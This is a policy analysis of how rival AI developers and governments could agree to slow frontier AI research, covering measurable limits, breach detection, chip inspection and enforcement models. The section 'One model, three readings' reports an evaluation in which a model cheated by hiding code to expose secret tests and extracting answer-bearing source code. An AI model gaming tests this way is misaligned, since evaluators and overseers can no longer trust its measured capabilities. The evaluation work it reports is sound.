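The choice of what to limit affects how often rivals would disagree and how many false alarms they would face. The last column of the next table gives rough judgments rather than measurements.

| What the rule limits | Who can observe it | How soon new methods blur it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model | The developer exactly, its chip and cloud suppliers partly, outsiders by estimate | Within a year or two, as better algorithms get more from the same compute |
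| Share of compute given to capability research | The developer's staff, or an auditor with access to its records | Immediately, because the developer can relabel projects |
| Automation of AI research | The developer's staff, from internal logs | Within months, as AI agents take over new kinds of work |
| Measured capability | Evaluators with access, and everyone after release | Often with the next model, which may outgrow the tests or exploit them |
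| Release dates | Everyone, on the day | The date stays clear, but the developer can use the model internally from the start |

Training compute is a useful measure because two rivals would add it up in roughly the same way. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then two years after signing, a developer at the ceiling can build a model that would originally have taken four times as much compute. The parties would also have to decide whether further training of a finished model counts toward its original total.

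In Gan's model, developers set the speed of the race by choosing what share of their compute to give to capability research, and a cap on that share would limit this choice directly. But only insiders can see the share, and they may honestly disagree about its size because some research, such as teaching a model to check its own work, makes the model both safer and more capable. A fixed cap on the share also allows twice as much capability research once a developer has doubled its total compute.

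A limit on automation is meant to address the possibility that AI systems will speed up their own development. Suppose AI agents propose experiments, write the code and run the tests, while a researcher approves a list of experiments each morning. One developer might honestly report this as research led by people, and another as research that is almost fully automated.

Release dates are the easiest to observe, but limiting them could encourage firms to break away. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms can hide their progress until deployment, a longer wait before deployment makes breaking away more attractive. A rule that delays releases without slowing research lengthens that wait.

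False alarms add up when firms use all five measures together. Suppose each measure has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per quarter, and firms respond if any of the five goes off. The chance of a false alarm then rises from 5 to 23 percent. If a breach affects only one measure, which detects it half the time, the chance of an alarm after a breach rises only from 50 to 59 percent. The shortest spell of racing that deters a breach rises from 3 quarters to 10. Training compute is probably the best single measure for a first agreement, provided the parties accept that they will have to revise the ceiling often.

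### One model, three readings

Negotiators will be tempted to write a limit in terms of capability, which is much closer than compute to what people fear, but an evaluation in June 2026 shows how difficult this could be. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50 percent time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

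| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

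If developers had promised to halt at 24 hours, OpenAI could have cited the first figure and carried on, and a rival could have cited either of the others and accused it of a breach. Agreeing on METR's standard scoring would help, but 24 hours is well inside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, so they could still dispute whether the model had reached the limit. Intervals can be wide even without cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

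Counting cheating as failure makes sense in a test, since a model that steals the answer has not solved the task. But if the score is used to enforce a limit, a developer near the threshold would benefit from its own model's cheating, because cheating lowers the score. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, which would give the parties something else to dispute.

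METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An expert body can settle a case that a measurement leaves open, much like the institution in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Whether rivals would accept the body's verdict depends on its neutrality. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on confidential information. A competitor deciding whether to halt its own training would want an evaluator whose findings the accused developer could not block.

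### Changing what developers expect

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was partly an attempt to create common knowledge. In it, employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control how fast automated AI research advances. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By the end of July, 1,171 people had signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

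The public list of names makes it common knowledge that many insiders want the option to slow down. A researcher at OpenAI who privately worried about the speed of progress can now see that senior people at Anthropic, Google and Meta share the worry, and knows that they can see the same list. But the signatories don't promise to slow down, and they don't define pacing or a breach of it. It is also still unclear what their employers would do with the option.

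Signing is also easy, which limits what a rival can infer from it. Suppose a developer thinks a rival is as likely to pace as not. To reach the required two-thirds, it needs evidence twice as likely to come from a rival that would pace as from one that would not. If senior staff would sign at 90 percent of companies that would pace and 60 percent of those that would not, their signatures raise the probability only to 60 percent.

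Chatham House, a policy institute in London, doubts that deliberate efforts of this kind can succeed between governments. It argues that durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. In its view, the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the trained parameters of its systems.

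A crisis could change behavior in two ways. It creates common knowledge immediately, because everybody sees it and knows that others have seen it. It can also change the payoffs. If a serious accident convinces both firms in the opening example that every outcome in which somebody races is worth 1 less than they had thought, the trust needed for pacing falls from two-thirds to one-half. There is some historical support for this. Hadfield and Weingast observe that constitutions typically become focal points in moments of crisis, and Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things a monarch could not do, such as suspend laws or raise taxes without Parliament's consent.

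Still, "only" is too strong for companies that already trust one another fairly well. In the earlier example, a firm was 85 percent sure of its rival's intentions but raced because it was only 75 percent sure that they read the rule alike. Raising the second figure to 95 percent brings p to 0.81 without a crisis. The claim is more persuasive for rival governments. If one government puts the chance that the other means to comply at 40 percent, even perfect clarity about the rule can't raise p above 0.4, which is too low even after the accident.

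A crisis may also fail to produce agreement. Chatham House itself warns that countries increasingly can't agree on basic facts, and that enforcement becomes impossible when they continually dispute who has complied. After an AI accident, each government might blame the other's system, or decide it needs a stronger system of its own. The English had a long list of familiar grievances, and they had the Declaration ready about three months after William of Orange landed with his army. Developers who waited for a crisis before defining a breach would have to do it under much greater pressure, while the technology was still changing.

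## Detecting a breach in time to respond

Even when all parties agree that a breach occurred, they may find out too late to do much about it, because a developer that has pulled ahead in secret keeps its lead after discovery. The other parties need to discover a breakout within the response window, the time in which they can still keep it from giving a decisive advantage.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) takes this point from nuclear arms control. A 1989 US government paper on verifying the START treaty distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. An inspectorate can collect information perfectly and still deter nobody if countermeasures aren't ready in time.

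### How long progress can stay hidden

In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. They also study a version in which a new AI model stays inside the firm for a fixed lag L before release. Until then it earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. A firm that races while its rival paces at speed g therefore builds a hidden lead of (1 − g)L. The rival races too once it finds out, but at the same speed, so the lead never shrinks.

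The earlier worked case (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2) shows how much the lag matters. Suppose the hazard takes a constant value h as soon as the released models pass the safety threshold. Per unit of current profit, breaking away is then worth

(1 − e^(−xL)) / x + e^(−xL) / (x + 0.5), where x = 1.5 + h.

The first term covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing forever is worth 0.4. With h = 0.9, breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival responds immediately and 0.417 if it never responds. The two options are equally good if the rival responds after a lag of 0.61.

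| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | any |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the pattern matters, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that the pattern holds generally. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag. If the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff and the hazard itself never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to a critical lag. If the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. In the example, a firm that raced without ever drawing a response would gain (1 − g)α in growth, but with the effective hazard that high, it would lose at least as much to the hazard. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

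Better monitoring therefore helps most when the danger is intermediate. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to the company. One assumption here is doubtful, because a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research may run a risk from the first day. A firm that recognized this would find breaking away less attractive than the table suggests.

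### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

Between countries, the response window depends on how quickly the one behind could overtake the one ahead. Gan models a leader and a follower that both want the most capable AI. The follower advances by doing its own research, at speed a, and by absorbing methods that spread from the leader. Gan calls this second channel diffusion, and it closes a share δ of the capability gap each month.

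If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less left to absorb. For a constant a and an initial gap G, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG/a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Suppose the follower is six months behind, has been keeping pace, and gets about four-fifths of its speed from diffusion. It then needs 12 months to cover the ground that the leader covered in six. If none of its speed came from diffusion, it would need only six.

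scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, draws the same distinction. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Published estimates nearly always give the first, because the second is a forecast, but the response window depends on the second.

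In Gan's baseline, a leader that halts alone can therefore wait about 12 months before the follower passes it. Gan's earlier result was that a common rule for three domestic developers cut capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power and the risk of disaster to 6 percent. But a country that adopted this rule would lose its lead to an unrestrained foreign follower after about 13.6 months. The smallest constant share of computing power for capability research that keeps the lead to the end is 0.85 percent, which leaves a 72 percent chance of a disaster in one country or the other, mostly from the follower's systems.

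If both countries pause capability research and continue safety research, the gap does not change. A 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the country that finishes first can end the danger from the other's systems. Without that assumption, the chance of disaster is still 79 percent with a 24-month pause, so the benefit depends largely on what the first country to finish does afterwards.

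### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan then asks whether both countries would keep such a pause. At a review date, each chooses to comply or to advance in secret. Each values survival at 1 and control over the technology at another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, while a country that breaks out successfully takes all of it. Developing the technology lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

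| Outcome for a country | Chance of disaster | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and nobody answers (T) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (P) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that breaks out is caught in time with probability q, in which case the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Breaking out therefore has an expected payoff of 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q, which is no more than the 2.5 from complying if q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. This is the threshold (T − C)/(T − P) from the compliance condition, applied to a probability instead of a delay.

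Next comes the amount of monitoring needed to reach that probability. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random at a rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32 percent requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, so a breach would stay hidden for 31 months on average. This surprisingly lax requirement is enough because a country considering a breakout has a lot to lose if it is caught early.

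Each country must also gain at least as much from the pause as it loses to monitoring. In the example, a mutual pause gives each country 1.5 more than a race would, and monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Together, the two limits mean the pause can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

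Deterrence in this sense is much weaker than prevention. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To have at least an even chance of catching a breakout, a government would need a monitoring level of m = 0.058 on the first day of the pause, slightly more than either country is willing to accept.

### The clock

Computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's baseline, it doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because research has diminishing returns. A secret program that starts later therefore has more computing power and takes less time to reach the frozen frontier, even though the gap between the two countries' frozen models stays the same.

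| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | no |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring would still deter a breakout, but each country would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than do that much monitoring. In Powell's account of war, the danger comes from a shift in power that both sides can foresee, but here a comparison of the two countries' best models would show no change.

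A fixed inspection standard fails for the same reason. A promise to discover any breach within ten months is enough at the start, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. At month 12 the follower needs only 8.61 months, so the inspectors could meet their standard and still report a breach after the leader had lost its lead. A longer agreement needs either a standard that tightens on a schedule or an earlier restart.

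The next table shows how far the date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| A restart takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
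| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |

The example stops at month 31.8 because a breakout begun from then on would not succeed before the pause's scheduled end at 36 months.

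Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Cutting the example's 10 percent risk by the same proportion raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. A country then gains less by breaking out, both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety programs, but the benefit remains as long as this raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

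Equality between the countries makes the pause harder to sustain, because a lead gives the country ahead some warning while the follower erases it. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but learns nothing from the leader erases a six-month lead in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, which is more than the countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much as in the baseline, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin, so cheap monitoring matters most between near equals.

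Unequal stakes can shorten or lengthen the pause, depending on which country expects more from a race. If the follower expects only 45 percent of control after a race, it also has a smaller share during a pause, but a successful breakout is worth as much to it as before. It has less reason to comply or pay for inspectors, so the pause can hold only until month 10.8. If the follower expects 55 percent, a breakout tempts it less and the pause can hold until month 25.7. The follower's share matters more than the leader's because, after the first day of the pause, a breakout by the follower leaves less time to respond than one by the leader.

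In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. By Gan's baseline numbers, the agreement would fail within two years unless its terms improved during that time.

### Whether the other side would restart

The pause relies on the threat that a country that discovers a breakout will restart its own program. It will do so only if a late, dangerous race is better for it than waiting. In the example, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat is credible. Restarting recovers half the control over the technology. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. The country also spends 0.6 more on development and adds 20 percentage points to the risk of losing its survival value of 1. These losses total 0.8, which leaves a net gain of 0.4 over waiting.

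A more dangerous race weakens the leader's threat to respond. The risks in the example are much milder than those in Gan's scenario for the physical side of the model, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. At that level of risk, the recovered control is worth only 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone, so the leader would rather wait than respond. Because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring deters it.

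Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. But at these risks the pause can't hold beyond month 10.4, so the agreement is self-enforcing for only a little over four months. Gan doesn't explain how two countries would get through the first six months, when neither has a reason to comply.

Lower risk doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development would cause a disaster 25 percent of the time, a race carries a 28 percent risk and the threat is credible from the first day. But a pause prevents less harm when the risk is lower, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. The agreement ends after about three days, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

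This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that a high enough hazard supports pacing even if nobody can see a breach. The results differ because the models treat the danger of a lone breakout differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most capable system, so a firm faces the same danger racing alone as racing its rival. In Gan's example, a lone breakout is half as dangerous as a race, and the country that succeeds takes full control. Danger therefore deters the rival's response more than it deters the breach. A government that expected its own secret program to be the careful one would see the choice as Gan does.

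### What the dates depend on

Gan's qualitative result is more reliable than any of its dates. If research capacity grows while both models stay frozen, the catch-up time must fall toward zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed critical window. When that happens depends on the payoffs and the monitoring cost. Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration, saying that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the monitoring cost is not based on data either. The six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75 percent risk of disaster at full speed come from the AI Futures Project's worked example and are judgments rather than measurements.

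The most questionable premise is that overtaking the leader temporarily is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the frozen leader. But once ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the top level first, at month 39.6. A breakout would therefore matter only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example for sabotage or coercion, and otherwise this follower has little reason to attempt one.

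The leader's temptation is harder to dismiss. Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If growing computing power shortens that window as well, the date moves up from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Gan also takes the growth of computing power as given, although negotiators could limit it. If neither country could add to its research capacity during the pause, the catch-up time would not fall. A cap on new chips could therefore prevent that fall, which a cap on training runs can't do. In the example, every finding is true, so there are none of the false alarms that were so expensive in Green and Porter's cartel. The example also covers only one round of decisions. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make agreement easier, since each country would have more future cooperation to lose.

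### How much Chinese developers depend on following

In Gan's model, the length of the window depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. With the six-month gap unchanged, the last month in which the pause can hold is 18.9 if diffusion from the leader provides 81 percent of the follower's initial speed, 8.0 if it provides 61 percent, and 2.5 if it provides 41 percent. Several estimates bear on this share for the United States and China.

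ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. It builds on two other estimates. The research group Epoch finds an average gap of about seven months between public releases. The think tank IFP starts from computing power, where the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP thinks this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, shortens that lead by 6.5 months.

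Other estimates of the present gap are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months, and quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks it could almost double without distillation. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may be narrowing, at least on the tasks the institute tested.

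These figures don't measure the diffusion share in Gan's model, but they put rough limits on the catch-up time. If the American labs halted and the Chinese labs kept their present pace with nothing new to copy, the Chinese labs would catch up in about six and a half months. If they could advance only as fast as their own computing power allows, IFP's estimate suggests it could take up to 13 months. Gan's critical window of 6.89 months is close to the bottom of that range. The same gap on today's benchmarks could therefore allow a pause of well over a year or no pause at all.

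There is good evidence that copying happens on a large scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into industry. The Hindustan Times article cites a report by Anthropic that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It is less clear how much capability this transfers. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs have stayed close only because of their talent, loopholes in chip export controls and distillation, but it competes with those labs and has campaigned for tighter controls.

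ChinaTalk describes several ways besides distillation that a trailing lab benefits from the labs ahead of it. A lab a few months behind can buy older training data for a fraction of the original price, use efficiency gains others have proven, and pick up ideas from blog posts, conversations or theft. The author therefore suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and concludes that the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than many people think.

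Labs could slow down by holding finished models back for longer. ChinaTalk argues that this would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. But a longer wait also lengthens the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which makes restraint harder to sustain. An evaluator who reports on unreleased models could resolve this conflict for American firms, which would learn how far a rival had got without giving anyone a model to copy.

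Cutting off diffusion lengthens the window directly. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, about twice as much as cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter. This result assumes that the follower doesn't change its behavior in response. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI lab from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying could close the gap but hardly ever lead to overtaking. A Chinese industry that learned to do without American models might fall back at first, but later it wouldn't slow down as it approached the leader.

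American officials also have no agreed target for the size of their lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Gan's condition offers a possible target, a lead large enough that the follower's catch-up time exceeds the time needed to restart plus the critical window. A government that instead wants the largest possible lead will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

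### What inspectors can check in 2026

Gan's model assumes a rate of detection but doesn't address whether inspectors could achieve it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals and divide the work into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They consider only whether each task is technically feasible, leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty.

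| Method | Status in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Researchers already use them to find data centers | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Records of chip sales and ownership | Researchers already trace most AI chips to an owner | Often give the owner but not the location |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Feasible, because few companies make them | Does not cover chips already sold |
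| Resident inspectors and cameras | Routine at nuclear sites, proposed for AI | May expose secrets |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside the chip | Proposed | May not work for every type of chip |
| Proof of what a training run did, or running parts of it again | Proposed | Details unfinished |
| Limits built into the chips | Proposed | No design that rival states trust |

Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. A site with 10,000 H100s (a standard AI chip of recent years) or their equivalent draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plants large enough to stand out on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and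 Barten think a government would find it difficult to hide a site with 100,000 chips, but they can't rule it out.

Ownership records narrow the search. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

How much a small hidden site matters depends on the limit on training runs. Proposals for a strict ceiling set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a reasonable estimate, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about a month and 10²⁷ in about eight years. A thousand, which satellites would probably miss, would reach 10²⁴ in a month. A high ceiling is therefore much easier to verify than a low one. But as training methods improve, smaller runs become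 dangerous, so the ceiling has to come down and inspectors have to look for ever smaller sites. Growing computing power drives Gan's clock, and better algorithms add a second.

Tracking new chips is easier. Only ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and three firms make the special memory they use. Inspectors at a handful of factories could follow each chip to a declared site, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true for some years. If an agreement were signed soon, inspectors would mainly have to find chips sold before it began, and the number of those chips would grow the longer signing was delayed.

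*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require governments to accept continuous on-site verification of how chips are used at declared sites. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic, and could restrict the connections between chips so that a site could run existing models but not train large new ones. The draft compares this to the round-the-clock surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses. It also assigns the treaty's technical body to develop better tools, which implies that the present ones are incomplete. If these methods fail, inspectors can make sure that the chips are switched off.

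### Limits built into the chips

A chip that checked its own use would make inspection less intrusive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed design in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This guarantee processor could certify what the chip had done or block certain operations.

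Rival governments would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. International staff would watch production and take apart a random sample of chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one in a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. They would also need a register of the older chips that lack the device, so the search for hidden sites would continue.

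If the device only certifies compliance, a government can break the rules at any time, but the others will soon know. All of them still own large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so the race that follows could be extremely fast. If the device blocks forbidden uses, no government can break the rules until one finds a flaw. That government may be able to free its own chips while its rivals' chips remain locked. A stronger barrier therefore makes a breach less likely but gives the first government to get past it a bigger lead.

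Aarne and Petrie express the value of fast detection as a simple condition. Let the cooperative outcome be worth 1, winning a race U, and losing it or suffering a disaster 0. If a race ends in disaster with probability D, and the first to defect otherwise wins with probability W, cooperation is stable when

U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

With U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the agreement holds only if W is below 0.74. If the others discover the defection immediately, W is near one-half and the agreement is safe. If the defector can build a large lead first, W may exceed 0.74. Raising U to 2 with the same D lowers the limit to 0.56, so even a small head start could break the agreement.

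They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the head start if D exceeds 1/U, but this doesn't follow from their inequality. When W is 1, the condition becomes D > 1 − 1/U. With U = 1.5, the risk of disaster has to exceed one-third rather than two-thirds, so in that case the agreement is more stable than they claim.

### What inspection gives away

Gan measures the burden of monitoring in money and effort. But according to Gan's summary of a 2020 argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure others of compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a missile base holds no extra missiles also learns where to aim an attack. At a data center, an inspector who can tell whether a training run is legal may also learn how the developer trains its models or how to sabotage the site.

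Gan leaves this out, but the example can show its effect. Suppose each country loses secrets worth 0.3 by admitting inspectors, a fifth of what it gains from the pause. The most monitoring either will fund falls from 0.0556 to 0.0444 findings per month. The critical window rises from 6.89 to 8.62 months, and the pause can hold only until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the secrets were worth 0.7, the critical window would be 12.9 months and the agreement could not begin.

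Leaks can also shorten the window. If the follower's inspectors bring home better training methods, diffusion speeds up and the follower would need less time to catch a halted leader. By admitting inspectors, the leader would then make a breakout easier. The leader's inspectors would pose less of this problem for the follower, which has fewer methods that the leader lacks, but the follower may have more reason to fear sabotage.

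Methods that reveal only whether a rule was followed would expose fewer secrets. A cryptographic proof could show that a training run stayed under a ceiling without revealing the data or the code, and a guarantee processor could do the same for a whole site. These two methods are the least developed in the table. The methods already in use, satellites and ownership records, reveal few secrets but can't show what a known data center is computing. An agreement signed in 2026 would have to rely on resident inspectors for that, so it would face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

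## Penalties and rewards that parties will carry out

Most of the available penalties for a breach also hurt the parties that impose them, so a violator may expect those parties to back down.

### Why the parties may forgive

The earlier example had payoffs of 3 for mutual compliance, 5 for cheating and 1 for mutual racing, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a detection lag of four quarters. Under grim trigger, the firms race permanently once a breach is discovered, which is worth 20 to each from that day. If they instead pardon the breach and return to the limit, each gets 60. The threat is subgame perfect, but the two chief executives can talk and both would prefer a pardon, so a firm that foresees the pardon has nothing to lose by cheating.

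An agreement is renegotiation-proof if, after a breach, the parties who have to punish it could not all do better by agreeing on a milder response. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, calls this collective rationality. This requirement suits treaties because diplomats meet face to face and can rewrite the terms.

Two firms can meet the requirement by choosing a different punishment. Suppose the offender has to keep the limit for four quarters after discovery while the victim races. The victim earns 5 a quarter instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive. The offender earns nothing for a year, but its future is still worth 48.9, compared with 20 from permanent racing, so it accepts. Cheating is then worth 58.4 in total, slightly less than the 60 from compliance. However, an offender that has pulled far ahead in secret may refuse, because it would do better to keep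 racing if it could earn more than about 2.4 a quarter in an open race.

With more than two parties, it is harder to find a punishment that the punishers prefer to a pardon. Barrett uses a group version of the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple case, each developer that keeps a limit pays a cost c and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all five keep the limit, each gets 5 − c. To punish a breach, the other four race for a quarter while the offender keeps the limit, so each of the four gets 1. They prefer this to a pardon only if c is at least 4.

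If keeping the limit costs each developer 4.5, the agreement gains each of them only 0.5, and the punishment is credible. If it costs 1.5, each gains 3.5, and nobody wants to suspend the agreement to punish one offender, so the more valuable agreement fails. With payoffs of this kind, n parties can sustain full cooperation only if n is no more than 1 + c, where c is the cost of keeping the limit, which means that none of them gains more than 1. Barrett concludes that full cooperation can be unsustainable among only three countries on some problems and sustainable among 200 on others.

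A narrower punishment also fails. Suppose c is 1.5 and only one developer may race for a quarter, while the offender and the other three keep the limit. The developer that races earns 4 instead of 3.5, so it would refuse to pardon the offender. But the other three lose 1 each and would gladly pay it to grant the pardon, and collective rationality allows such deals.

### Who joins and who stays out

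A party can also avoid a treaty's limits by never signing it or by withdrawing openly. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models this choice. *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through a case with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to all ten countries, and cutting q units costs a country q²/8.

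A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because the next unit would cost it more than 10. Treaty members choose what is best for them as a group, so each cuts 40k units in a treaty with k members. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
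| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

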